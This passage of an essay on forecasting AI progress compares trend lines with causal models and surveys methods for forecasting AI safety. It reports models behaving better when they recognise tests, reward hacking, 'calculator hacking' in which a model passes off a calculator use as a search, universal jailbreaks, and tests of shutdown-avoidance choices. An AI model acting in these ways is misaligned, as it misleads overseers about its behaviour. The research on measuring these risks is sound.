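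The comparison understates the value of the causal models in one respect. The drift forecaster treats the surprise as a shock that doesn't affect next year's pace, and so would predict a return to 15.7 points a year from the new level. A forecaster who believes in the feedback loop expects the faster pace to continue or increase. The two predictions differ by 14 points over the following year, enough to show up in the index even with noisy scores. If the feedback is real and as strong as METR thinks, data from 2027 should distinguish the two kinds of model far better than data from 2026 did.

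However, the update doesn't independently support METR's estimate, because the forecasters took the factor of 1.7 from METR and asked what would follow from it. Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the update but thinks it goes too far, and puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also thinks that people who needed this assessment to change their minds had been ignoring months of statements from the companies.

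### A larger model, or a company catching up

Toby Ord, a philosopher, objects most directly to the 1.9 figure. Mythos came out of a much larger training run than earlier Claude models, and such runs usually bring a one-off jump. When Ord treats that jump separately, he gets a pace of only 1.4 times the old one. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the scores are just the part of METR's evidence that Anthropic allowed it to publish, and not the main reason for its conclusion. METR says the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously.

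Both points can be right, and the difference matters a good deal in judging who was surprised. The table applies METR's 80% share to several estimates of the total.

| Pace compared with before October 2025 | Speed-up due to AI |
|---|---|
| 1.3 (low end of METR's judgement) | 1.2 |
| 1.4 (Ord) | 1.3 |
| 1.9 (AECI) | 1.7 |
| 3 (high end of METR's judgement) | 2.6 |

Greenblatt now says his forecast of 1.15 to 1.3 was badly wrong, which matches METR's reading, but on Ord's reading it was roughly correct and nobody needed to revise anything. The public can check the argument about the curve but not the evidence that is supposed to outweigh it.

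Released models from all companies show less acceleration. The frontier on Epoch AI's public index rose at about its usual pace from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic's speed-up looks smaller against its competitors than against its own past. To explain this, METR suggests that Anthropic was catching up or that its models were less closely tuned to the tests than its rivals' models. If Anthropic was catching up, part of its acceleration will end once it has caught up, because a company can copy or rediscover only what others have already found. The economist Karthik Tadepalli examined the public data expecting to cast doubt on METR's result, but ended up convinced by it.

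The multiple may also be too high because it compares recent progress with growth between 2023 and 2025, which METR notes may have been unusually low. If that earlier slope was 20% below the company's normal rate, 1.9 times that slope is only about 1.5 times normal.

### Faster growth of the inputs

A different causal model could explain the acceleration without any feedback. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* summarises an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to account for much of the acceleration. They leave open how much of it came from AI.

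Money was certainly available, as Anthropic's revenue tripled in the first three months of 2026, an annualised growth rate of 81 times, according to Todd. At that point he also doubted that AI assistance could explain Mythos Preview. AI was making researchers more productive, but only one of 18 surveyed internally thought the model could already replace an entry-level research scientist.

If METR is right that training compute didn't grow faster than before, training compute can't be the reason that progress did. But spending also buys experiments, staff, data and the computing time that coding agents use, and any of these could have grown faster while training compute stayed on trend. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, for example, experiment compute drives algorithmic progress, so faster growth in that input alone would be enough. METR had figures on headcount and on spending for AI agents,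 and presumably took them into account, but outsiders can't use its public version to separate the effects of these inputs.

The two accounts overlap on spending on AI agents, which is both an input to research and the way AI does research. Imas and Garicano could count a dollar spent on running Claude as growth in inputs, while METR counts the same dollar as acceleration due to AI. They would then disagree only about the label. Their forecasts still differ, because a budget can't triple every quarter for long, while a loop in which better systems do more of the research could continue after spending levels off.

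Either way, a trend line fitted to past dates leaves out the cause. A forecaster who modeled inputs would still have needed to predict Anthropic's unusually fast revenue growth, which Anthropic itself had not planned for.

### Sixteen minutes at OpenAI, nine at Google

All of these figures come from tests with clear answers. The technology writer Ramez Naam compares them with data companies have published on how well AI does their own work. In September 2026, OpenAI released data on how often its systems completed real research tasks of various lengths, and it extended the data in November. Google DeepMind published a similar chart for one period. Naam looks for the task length at which the systems complete 80% of tasks.

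| | 80% horizon on real work | Estimate from benchmark scores, as a multiple of it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | about 16 minutes | 33 |
| Google | about 9 minutes | 41 |

The benchmark estimates come from converting index scores into METR-style horizons, and the multiples correspond to 80% horizons of about nine hours and six hours. The original *AI 2027* scenario projected that systems would by now manage tasks that take several months, which Naam estimates is more than 100 times too high.

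Several things shrink the gap without closing it. Naam had to adjust OpenAI's data for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faulty tools, and the 16 minutes are higher than the figure OpenAI reports. METR's task lengths are also based on skilled people who are new to the material, and METR had pointed out that an expert who knows the code can be up to ten times faster. Dividing by ten leaves 3.3-fold and 4.1-fold gaps, or about two doublings, which would take less than a year at the recent pace. Naam acknowledges that Kokotajlo and colleagues had also warned that real work could lag behind benchmarks.

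A constant gap would matter little to the choice between forecasting methods, since it changes the level of the trend but not the slope. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is growing. Between June and October 2026, OpenAI's 80% horizon on real work rose much more slowly than either the METR trend or *AI 2027* implies. If that continues, both the trend line and the causal model are extrapolating a quantity that is diverging from the one people care about, and neither would deserve credit for predicting it well. Four months is a short period, though, and researchers probably give AI different tasks as the systems improve. People who trust a system more will give it harder work, which lowers its success rate at any given task length.

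METR's finding and Naam's are compatible if AI helps mainly as an assistant. In METR's interviews, people said that AI sped up research in this way but still rarely made fully autonomous contributions. A system that fails one time in five on 16-minute tasks can save a lot of time if a person can quickly check the result and try again. One Anthropic researcher described people giving Claude ten ideas at once and seeing which worked.

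Research sped up five months earlier than *AI 2027* predicted, if METR is right, but the ability of AI systems to do long tasks alone is far behind the scenario. The two findings come from different companies, but nobody has suggested that Anthropic's systems are a hundred times better than OpenAI's on real work. In the scenario, research speeds up because systems can do long tasks alone. The loop that *AI 2027* described does seem to have started, but with systems much less independent than it assumed would be necessary. The curve it used to link autonomy to research speed must therefore be wrong, even though its date for the speed-up was nearly right.

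## Forecasting progress in safety

METR's trend line and the *AI 2027* scenario both predict what AI systems will be able to do. The same methods could in principle predict how safe those systems will be. For example, they could predict how often next year's model will deceive users or give out dangerous information, how long an expert will need to get past its safeguards, how often it will recognise that it is being tested, or how far its written reasoning will reveal what it is doing. A long, consistent series of measurements is harder to build for each of these than for capability.

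### Why safety series are short

Developers keep changing their safety tests, and the way they choose new ones distorts comparisons between models. OpenAI's system cards, the safety documents it publishes with its models, include results on "Challenging Prompts". *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes these as real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Because the prompts were selected for those failures, the earlier models do badly on them. A successor that is no safer will probably do better, because some of the original failures happened by chance.

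Developers also train against the failures they find. If forecasters predict that a model will leak dangerous information once in a thousand attempts, the developer may fix the problem before release, and the forecast then looks wrong. Forecasts of COVID-19 deaths faced a similar difficulty because people changed their behaviour.

A short series is a poor basis for extrapolating how robust safeguards will be. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two systems released six months apart. For the earlier system, an expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak, an attack that gets a system to answer many kinds of forbidden request. The later one took more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long. A drift forecast from these two points gives 280 hours after another six months and 11,200 hours, or more than five working years, after twelve.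 Yet AISI found that some recent systems fell to basic, widely available jailbreaks. It thinks robustness depends mostly on how much effort the developer puts into defences, and it warns readers not to treat its report as a forecast.

A low rate of misbehaviour is also ambiguous, because a model may behave well only when it recognises a test. If it recognises a share $w$ of the test prompts, the measured rate is

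$$r_{\text{test}} = w\,r_{\text{recognised}} + (1-w)\,r_{\text{unrecognised}}$$

Suppose a model misbehaves on 1% of the prompts it recognises as tests and on 10% of the others. If $w$, the share of test prompts it recognises, rises from 20% to 90% between two versions, the measured rate falls from 8.2% to 1.9%, although users would see no improvement. Recognition rates can be very high. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 labelled almost 100% of the items in traditional test sets as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations.

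A forecaster could correct for models' recognition that they are being tested if it grew predictably. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) claims it does, based on 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters, but the study left out the Qwen family because its results were anomalous. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) found no such regularity within two families. It measured how well a classifier could detect this awareness in a model's internal activity, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In Gemma 2, the score fell from 0.756 to 0.586 as models grew from 2 to 27 billion parameters. In Qwen 2.5, it rose to 0.792 at 3 billion, dropped to 0.690 at 7 billion and ended at 0.730. A forecaster who drops the families that don't fit can't know whether the next model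 will resemble them.

A similar problem arises because graders need a model's written reasoning to detect some kinds of misbehaviour. If the true rate of deception stays the same, but graders catch 80% of one model's deceptive answers and only 40% of its successor's, the reported rate halves. AISI expects that more capable models might do harder tasks while writing down fewer steps, but it gives no rate for forecasters to extrapolate.

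### From a thousand queries to a hundred thousand

Some safety forecasts avoid these problems by staying with one model. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, set a forecast based on statistical theory against a simpler one. A developer may test a model on a thousand queries before release, while users will send vastly more. The test will probably miss a failure that occurs once in 50,000 queries. Their method estimates such risks from the test queries that came closest to failing:

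1. For each test query, estimate the elicitation probability $p$, the chance that a single answer shows the harmful behaviour. Even a query that the model has always refused may have a small chance of success.
2. Convert it to a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, which rises with $p$ and spreads out the tiny values.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, note the share $S$ of all test queries that score at least as high.
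4. Fit a straight line through these ten points, $\log S = a\psi + b$, where $a$ is negative.
5. Extend the line to a share of $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of queries in deployment, and convert the resulting score back to a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme-value theory, the statistics of the largest values in big samples. Under fairly general conditions, the upper end of a distribution approaches one of three shapes, whatever the middle looks like. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel, for which $\log S$ is linear in the score. This implies that $-\log p$ for the most dangerous queries falls as a power of $n$.

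For example, suppose the most dangerous 1 in 100 queries have elicitation probabilities of at least $10^{-8}$, and the most dangerous 1 in 1,000 have at least $10^{-4}$. The exponent halves when $n$ increases tenfold. If it keeps halving, the threshold is $10^{-2}$ for 1 in 10,000 and $10^{-1}$ for 1 in 100,000. Even if the model looked safe on 1,000 test queries, about 1 in 100,000 deployment queries would then elicit the harmful behavior at least 10% of the time.

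The baseline is a log-normal model, which fits a bell curve to all the scores and estimates the extremes from the curve's mean and standard deviation. Both methods estimate two numbers, so the theory-based one isn't more complex. But it uses only the 10 worst of 1,000 test queries, because the theory implies that ordinary queries are little help in predicting the worst ones.

To score both methods, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 queries and compared the forecasts with results from much larger samples. They also tested how 100,000 system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model) affected a model's answers to multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself. The table gives the average errors in powers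 of ten, so an error of 1 means a forecast was off by a factor of ten.

| Quantity forecast | Extreme-value method | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse: highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Misuse: share of queries above a danger threshold, from 1,000 test queries | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| Misuse: chance of at least one harmful answer, from 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned choices: highest probability | 0.06 | 0.12 |
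| Misaligned choices: share of system prompts that cause one | 1.05 | 4.10 |

The theory helped most in forecasting how common dangerous queries are, where its typical error was a factor of 6, compared with 11,000 for the log-normal model. It also underestimated the highest misuse probability, which is more dangerous than overestimating it, in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal model. But the two methods forecast the worst case about equally well when Jones and colleagues averaged the misaligned choices over groups of ten questions.

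Even the better method can be far off, since an error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of 50. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by an average of at least 3.5 powers of ten.

The method predicts only what happens when one model receives more queries of the same kind. The next model will have its own $a$ and $b$, and forecasting those would again require a series across releases. Attackers who adapt their queries to the model would break the assumption that the test resembles deployment. The largest extrapolation in the experiments was a factor of a thousand, whereas going from a thousand test queries to a billion real ones is a factor of a million.

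### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI forecast how often a new model would misbehave after release, and compared the accuracy of their forecast with that of a no-change forecast. They took recent conversations with the old model, removed its last reply and had the new model write a replacement. An automated grader counted the misbehaviour in the new replies. For GPT-5.4, they predicted the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the outcomes, although they updated the method after the model's release.

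The forecasts were typically quite close, with a median error of a factor of 1.5 across several GPT-5 releases. But in only 11 of the 20 categories was the simulation closer to GPT-5.4's actual rate than a forecast of no change was, and its average score was no better ($p = 0.66$).

| Change from the previous model's rate | Categories | Simulation closer than no change |
|---|---|---|
| at least 1.5-fold | 11 | 8 |
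| less than 1.5-fold | 9 | 3 |

OpenAI emphasises the first row because large changes matter most for a decision to release. But this row contains only categories where the no-change forecast turned out to be wrong by a factor of 1.5 or more, and nobody could have identified them beforehand. Even in this row, if the categories were independent and the two methods equally good, a result at least this favourable to the simulation would occur 11% of the time.

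The simulation did better against OpenAI's existing tests, beating forecasts based on Challenging Prompts in 6 of 9 categories ($p = 0.047$). For the 13 larger changes across releases, it correctly predicted whether a misbehaviour would become more or less common in 12 cases. The prompts, which OpenAI had been using for launch decisions, were right in 7, little better than chance.

The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a browser tool as a calculator and presents this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. To find out why, they replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, which removed any error from outdated prompts. Most of the error remained, so the cause was the simulated environment. With a perfect environment, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5.

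Outsiders can run a weaker version on WildChat, a public collection of conversations. OpenAI found that 95% of these predictions were within a factor of 11 of the true rate. Neither version can measure behaviour much rarer than one message in 200,000, and both need a finished model. They can inform a decision to release that model, but they can't predict how safe models will be two years from now.

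### Predicting safety from capability

To forecast the safety of a model that doesn't exist yet, a forecaster needs a predictor that can itself be forecast. General capability is the obvious candidate. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how closely general capability tracked safety scores. They combined 12 capability benchmarks into one score for each of 26 chat models, much as Pimpale and colleagues did with PC-1. They then correlated the models' ranking on this score with their ranking on safety tests. A positive correlation means that more capable models scored as safer. The last column is the square of the correlation.

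| Test | What it measures | Correlation with capability | Share of variation in rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | knowledge of moral norms | 0.82 | 68% |
| TruthfulQA | avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 | 66% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | resistance to attack | −0.31 | 10% |
| Sycophancy | not echoing the user's opinion | −0.67 | 45% |
| WMDP, biology | lacking hazardous knowledge | −0.88 | 77% |

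Scores on about half of the benchmarks that Ren and colleagues examined rose closely with capability. They called it safetywashing when developers present such gains as progress in safety.

If a safety score correlates strongly with capability, whether positively or negatively, a forecaster can extend the capability trend and convert the result into a safety score. This could work for hazardous knowledge, where it would predict worse safety scores. It would hardly help with jailbreaks, where the correlation is weak. AISI later found a similarly weak correlation between capability and resistance to attack ($R^2$ of 0.097), which would reduce a forecaster's typical error by only 5%.

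In Jacob Steinhardt's forecasting contest, forecasters underestimated capability but overestimated the robustness of image classifiers. Inferring robustness from the true capability scores, on the assumption that the two rise together, would have made the robustness forecast less accurate by raising a number that was already too high.

Even an accurate two-step forecast may predict only capability under another name. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) separates the two for robot planning. The share of safe plans was roughly

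$$S \approx F \times I$$

where $F$ is the share of tasks for which the model finds a workable plan and $I$ is its tendency to choose a safe one. Across 18 open models, $F$ rose with size while $I$ stayed between 38% and 57%. If $I$ is 50% and $F$ doubles from 40% to 80%, safe plans rise from 20% to 40%. A trend line would then predict 60% for the next equal step, but $F$ can't exceed 100%, so safe plans can't exceed 50% unless $I$ improves. Here a model with two factors predicts a ceiling that past safety scores alone don't reveal.

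Combining many safety tests into an index like the ECI wouldn't solve the problem, because the tests don't measure one thing. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examined 56 benchmarks and found that tests of the same capability ranked models consistently, while tests of the same safety concept did not. It doesn't conclude that the safety tests are badly made, since a concept such as safety may have several dimensions. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) found three separate abilities behind eight safety benchmarks taken by 134 models, and a single factor explained only 47% of the variation. One of the three was strictness in refusing requests, which raised scores on tests of harmful requests and lowered them on OR-Bench-Hard, a test of needless refusals. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) reports a median correlation of only 0.22 between benchmarks of AI agents, and it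 doesn't infer a common safety factor either.

Forecasters could instead predict one specific harm from several benchmarks. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes this for harmful uplift, the extra help that a model gives someone trying to do damage. Measuring uplift directly in experiments with people can take months, so a regression on public benchmark scores would give an earlier estimate for each new model. But the regression could easily overfit, because it has a coefficient for every benchmark and only one observation per model studied.

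### Forecasts from training

Causes closer to the behaviour may predict it better than general capability does. In *Alignment Forecasting* (2026), an AI auditor samples 100 to 200 of the 1,000 examples in a training set and writes a short report. A statistical model with four inputs then estimates whether training on that set will make a given misbehaviour more common, and the study scores the forecasts on 426 held-out cases. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, describes a model that uses measurements from the training process to predict later reward hacking, in which an AI system exploits flaws in how its success is measured. Given one case that leads to reward hacking and one that doesn't, the model ranks them correctly 82% of the time. This ranking is useful for deciding which training runs to inspect, but the predicted rates may still be wrong. These forecasts need the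 training data or a run in progress, so they predict only slightly further ahead than OpenAI's simulation.

### A small test with system cards

System cards already contain enough data for a small test of longer-range forecasts. OpenAI reports Challenging Prompts results for successive GPT-5 models, and Williams and colleagues used the results for nine categories. A forecaster could take the failure rates of two successive models on the same prompts, with the same grader, and publish three forecasts for the next model: no change, a repeat of the last step, and a rate based on the expected rise in the ECI. The ECI forecast should use one slope for all nine categories rather than fit a separate line to two points in each.

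No change would again be a serious competitor. Suppose the logarithm of a failure rate moves by an average step $\mu$ plus a random shock of standard deviation $K$ at each release. The expected squared errors are

$$\text{no change: } \mu^2 + K^2 \qquad\qquad \text{repeat the last step: } 2K^2$$

so repeating the last step is better only if the average step is larger than the typical shock. One release wouldn't settle the question, because a model that refuses more requests will probably fail less in most categories at once, so the nine results aren't independent. The developer would also have to report how often each model recognised the prompts as a test, or the winning method might only have predicted recognition.

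## When an added cause or parameter earns its place

Repeating the last change in a safety score can give a worse forecast than assuming no change, even when the underlying trend is real, because a single noisy change is a poor estimate of the trend. The same trade-off applies when choosing between a trend line and a causal model. Adding a cause helps when the error it removes is larger than the error from estimating its effect and predicting its future values.

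### Bias against variance

Suppose some cause will move progress away from its trend by an amount $\Delta$. A forecaster who leaves the cause out is wrong by $\Delta$. One who includes it has to estimate $\Delta$, and the estimate may be right on average but still has a variance $V$. Later shocks, with variance $S$, affect both forecasts equally. The expected squared errors are

$$\text{trend line: } \Delta^2 + S \qquad\qquad \text{causal model: } V + S$$

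so the causal model is better when $V < \Delta^2$. Statisticians call $\Delta$ the bias of the simpler forecast.

Shmueli (2011), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, gives the condition for a regression. Leaving out one true cause improves the predictions on average when

$$\sigma^2 > \beta^2 \sum \tilde{x}^2$$

where $\sigma$ is the size of the noise, $\beta$ is the cause's true effect, and $\tilde{x}$ is the part of the cause that the model's other inputs don't already account for. Dividing by the sum and taking square roots gives

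$$|\beta| < \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\sum \tilde{x}^2}}$$

and the right-hand side is the standard error of the estimated effect. A real cause therefore makes predictions worse if its effect is smaller than the standard error with which the forecaster can estimate it.

According to Shmueli, leaving out a real cause tends to improve forecasts when the data are noisy, the cause's effect is small, the inputs are highly correlated, and there are few observations or the omitted cause has varied little. The effect of compute on AI progress probably isn't small. But the data are few and noisy, and compute has grown so steadily that the date already accounts for most of its variation. Lafond and colleagues fitted a single parameter to each technology partly because extra parameters often make forecasts worse when records are as short as theirs.

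The regression condition applies to predictions under circumstances like those in the data, but if compute growth falls sharply, $\Delta$ could be far larger than any value in the data.

### A hypothetical slowdown in compute

Suppose a trend of 3 doublings a year is half due to growth in compute. If compute growth then drops by a fraction $c$, progress slows to $3 - 1.5c$ doublings a year. A forecast that extends the old trend will be too high by $1.5c$ doublings after one year.

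A causal forecaster subtracts a correction, which is 3 times the estimated share due to compute times the estimated drop. Both estimates are right on average and their errors are independent. The share has a standard error of 0.3, which shifts the correction by $0.9c$. The drop has a standard error of 0.2, which shifts it by 0.3. Independent errors add as squares, so the typical error is

$$\sqrt{0.81c^2 + 0.09}$$

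The forecaster can also apply only part of the correction. Applying a fraction $w$ leaves a bias of $(1-w)\Delta$ and a variance of $w^2V$, and the total is smallest at

$$w = \frac{\Delta^2}{\Delta^2 + V}$$

The table gives the errors in doublings after one year, leaving out the shocks.

| Drop in compute growth | Trend line | Full causal correction | Best fraction to apply | Error with that fraction |
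|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| 25% | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.44 |
| 100% | 1.50 | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.80 |

The line is better for drops below 25% and the causal model for larger ones. The formula leaves out the product of the two errors, and including it would move the crossover to 29%. A mixture with the right weight beats both in every row, and its percentage advantage over the better of the two is largest when they are equally accurate.

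Dividing the causal model's squared error by the line's gives a more general version of the condition:

$$\left(\frac{0.3}{0.5}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{0.2}{c}\right)^2 < 1$$

Each bracket is a standard error divided by the quantity being estimated. If a forecaster knows the effect to within 60% and the drop to within 40%, the sum is $0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52$, and the correction is worth making. If both are uncertain by 80%, the sum is 1.28, and the line is the better forecast even though the cause is real.

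All of this assumes that the causal forecaster is right on average. Someone who expects compute growth to halve when it doesn't fall at all will be off by 0.75 doublings, while the trend line is exactly right. Daniel Kokotajlo's argument in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* in December 2025 carried this risk. He suggested that progress had sped up because companies had rapidly expanded reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. They couldn't keep expanding it at that rate once it took up most of their training compute, so he expected growth to start falling back towards its long-run average. The mechanism was plausible, and he called the opposite outcome possible. But in the following months the public ECI frontier kept its pace and METR found that Anthropic's own index sped up, so correcting for this cause would have made the forecast worse.

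### Why forecasters often just take the average

The best fraction depends on the true effect, which the forecaster doesn't know. Suppose compute growth halves, as the forecaster expects, and the true correction is 0.75 doublings. Suppose also that the forecaster's estimate of the share due to compute is one standard error too low or too high, and that the forecaster uses it to calculate both the correction and the weight.

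| Estimated share (true share 0.5) | Full correction | Calculated weight | Error with calculated weight | Error with a weight of one half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| 0.8 | 1.20 | 0.77 | 0.17 | 0.15 |

A fixed weight of one half does slightly better both times. When the estimated share is too low, the correction is too small, and the calculated weight shrinks it further.

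Clark and McCracken (2008), in *Combining Forecasts From Nested Models*, found that combining two models' forecasts reduced error in simulations based on US inflation. The short model used only past inflation, and the fuller one added five measures of the business cycle. The fuller model generated the simulated data, but they set the effects of the extra variables so that the two models were about equally accurate. Over 20 quarters, combining the one-quarter-ahead forecasts with the theoretically best weight reduced the mean squared error by 2.6% compared with the short model. A simple average did equally well, and estimating the weight from the data reduced the error by 1.8%.

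When Clark and McCracken gave the extra variables stronger effects, mixing the two models' forecasts helped less. In one such simulation, the fuller model had a mean squared error about 15% lower than the short one's, and the best mixture improved on that by less than one percentage point. Their formula also puts more weight on the fuller model as data accumulate, because its coefficients become more precise. But in the simulation with five extra variables, the best weight on the short model was still about a third after another 80 quarters, or 20 years.

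Simple averages of forecasts do surprisingly well, which economists call the forecast combination puzzle. In theory, a forecaster should give more weight to models with smaller errors and account for how those errors are correlated. In *Forecast combinations*, Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022) review more than 50 years of attempts to do this and find that equal weights are hard to beat. In the M4 competition, which tested methods on many different series, an equal-weight combination came third on yearly data. AI forecasters have a short past record to work from, and the process they are forecasting may have changed. Wang and colleagues recommend simple averages in both situations, or weights that ignore the correlations when the record is short.

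The usual explanation for the puzzle is estimation error. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) describes theoretical and numerical work in which the estimated best weight was often further from the true one than equal weights were. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) instead emphasises that two mixtures of the same models must have surprisingly different weights before their accuracy differs meaningfully. The compute example also fits this account. If compute growth halves, any weight between 0.32 and 1 gives a smaller error than either the line or the full correction. A weight of one half gives an error of 0.46 doublings, barely worse than the 0.44 at the best weight.

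Averaging forecasts reduces error much less when they all err in the same direction. Wang and colleagues note that errors cancel best when forecasts fall on opposite sides of the outcome, which is rare because forecasters tend to use similar data and methods. The 207-day and four-month lines both predicted too low a horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, so their average was less accurate than the four-month line alone. A trend line and a causal model fitted to the same METR horizons may also share much of their error.

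Forecasters also have to combine their ranges. If they give each model's probability distribution equal weight, the variance of the result is

$$\text{average variance} + \left(\frac{\text{difference between the central forecasts}}{2}\right)^2$$

Disagreement between the models therefore widens the combined forecast's range. Wang and colleagues warn that this can make the combined forecast underconfident, even if each model's range was the right width. This is less of a worry for time horizons, because METR's published interval for one-month tasks left out the chance that the trend would change.

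### Months ahead and years ahead

A steady slowdown makes the line's error grow in proportion to time. An error in the causal correction grows equally fast, but the error from shocks grows only with the square root of time. The next table adds shocks of half a doubling a quarter, as in earlier examples, to the case where compute growth halves immediately and stays at that rate. The table leaves out errors in the trend's original slope.

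| Time ahead | Trend line | Full causal correction | Two thirds of the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| 1 year | 1.25 | 1.14 | 1.09 |
| 4 years | 3.6 | 2.9 | 2.7 |

Over three months, the causal model reduces the typical error by only 3%, because nearly all of the error comes from shocks. Over four years, it reduces the typical error by 18%.

Over several years, the inputs also have more time to change. Developers have already bought most of the chips they will use in the next few months, so a sudden drop in compute growth is unlikely and extrapolating the trend is usually good enough. Over five years, a large drop is more plausible, but its size and date are harder to predict. A longer forecast favours the causal model only if the expected change grows faster than the uncertainty about it.

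Tom Davidson's model, which predicts when AI could automate most work, shows how much a forecast can depend on its inputs. With Davidson's original settings, it predicted artificial general intelligence, AI that can do almost everything, in 2040. Compute and algorithms then improved faster than he had expected. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, updating those inputs moves the date roughly a decade earlier, to the late 2020s or early 2030s. Underestimating algorithmic progress similarly affected the Bio Anchors forecast.

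### Inputs known in advance

Forecasters can sometimes see an input before it affects progress. For example, data centres take time to build, so construction sites and chip orders give some idea of next year's compute. If this cuts the standard error of $c$ from 0.2 to 0.05, the causal model beats the line for any drop above about 6%, instead of 25%. If forecasters know the drop exactly, the causal model's error is $0.9c$ and the line's is $1.5c$, so the causal model is better for a change of any size. The only remaining condition is that the effect must be larger than its standard error, as in the regression.

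In 1983 the economist Richard Ashley proposed a criterion for whether forecasts of the wider economy are accurate enough to use as inputs to another forecasting model. *Testing for the usefulness of forecasts* (2011) adds three statistical tests for that criterion. Before putting forecasts of compute growth into a model, someone forecasting AI progress could similarly compare earlier ones with the growth that followed.

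A known change in an input may not noticeably affect the outcome. If every developer stopped training for two weeks and never made up the lost time, compute growth for the year would fall by about 4%. In the example, that would remove 0.06 doublings, far too little to notice among the shocks. If only one developer stopped, a competitor might set the next record anyway. A lasting limit that halved compute growth for all developers would remove 0.75 doublings in the first year and another 0.75 in each later year.

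Data centres under construction are a similar case. A forecaster who knows their total capacity still has to guess how much of it developers will use for training and experiments rather than for serving customers. The standard error of $c$ should include this uncertainty, or the correction will look more reliable than it is.

### Research feedback

Feedback from AI to AI research could speed up progress, so the correction has the opposite sign, but the condition is the same. Suppose a forecaster in late 2025 expected this feedback to add 20% to the pace of progress, with a standard error of 30 percentage points. The squared relative error is 2.25, so the best forecast adds about 6%, less than a third of the expected effect. Suppose the forecaster now believes, after METR's assessment of Anthropic, that the feedback adds 70%, with a standard error of 35 points. The squared relative error falls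 to 0.25, and the best forecast adds 56%, four fifths of the expected effect.

The standard errors are invented, but the example shows how a forecaster could reasonably have left most of the feedback out of a forecast for 2026 and include it in one for 2027. The mechanism was equally plausible on both dates, but the evidence about its size had changed. Because METR's most informative evidence is redacted, outsiders may want to use a standard error larger than 35 points.

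Feedback loops also magnify errors in their parameters. If each doubling of progress leads to another $f$ doublings through faster research, and those lead to more in turn, the total is

$$1 + f + f^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-f}$$

At $f = 0.5$, the loop doubles progress. If the true value is 0.3, it multiplies progress by 1.4, and if it is 0.7, by 3.3. At 1 or above, the sum has no finite value. An error of 0.2 in $f$ can therefore mean the difference between a modest acceleration and a very large one, and the multiplier changes more when $f$ is 0.2 higher than when it is 0.2 lower.

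### Long causal chains

Many causal models multiply a series of estimates. For example, a forecaster might multiply expected investment by chips per dollar, the share of chips used for research, research output per chip, and capability per unit of research. Green and Armstrong consider it useful to break a problem into parts, but they warn that multiplying the parts can also multiply their errors.

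If each of $k$ independent estimates is right on average and has a relative standard error $r$, the squared relative error of their product is

$$(1 + r^2)^k - 1$$

With $r = 0.4$, the squared relative error of the product is 0.16 for one estimate, 0.56 for three and 1.10 for five. At five it exceeds 1, so the forecaster would do better to leave out the whole chain. The five squared errors add up to only 0.80. The rest comes from combinations, such as two estimates that are both too high.

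Puy, Beneventano and colleagues (2022), in *Models with higher effective dimensions tend to produce more uncertain estimates*, found this pattern in models of physical systems. One model tracks radioactive material from a waste store through a surrounding buffer and then rock to people who drink contaminated water. As the researchers added each stage, the number of parameters that noticeably affected the result rose from 1 to 2, then 5, then 6, and the result became more uncertain each time. The largest increase came when they added the rock. They therefore suggest that regulators limit the radioactivity leaving the buffer, which the model can predict better, instead of the dose people receive.

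AI forecasters could do something similar. A model may predict effective compute reasonably well but become unreliable when it converts effective compute into the date at which AI replaces all programmers, because nobody knows what time horizon AI would need to replace them. In that case, people who can act on a forecast of effective compute would find it more useful than the date.

Choosing among equations adds further uncertainty. To estimate how much water a crop needs, modellers can use any of about 50 formulas for evaporation from soil and plants, and two of the most common can differ by a factor of two. Puy and colleagues found that letting the formula vary made the result much more uncertain than either formula did alone. A modeller of AI progress who uses only one equation for research output also leaves out the uncertainty from choosing an equation.

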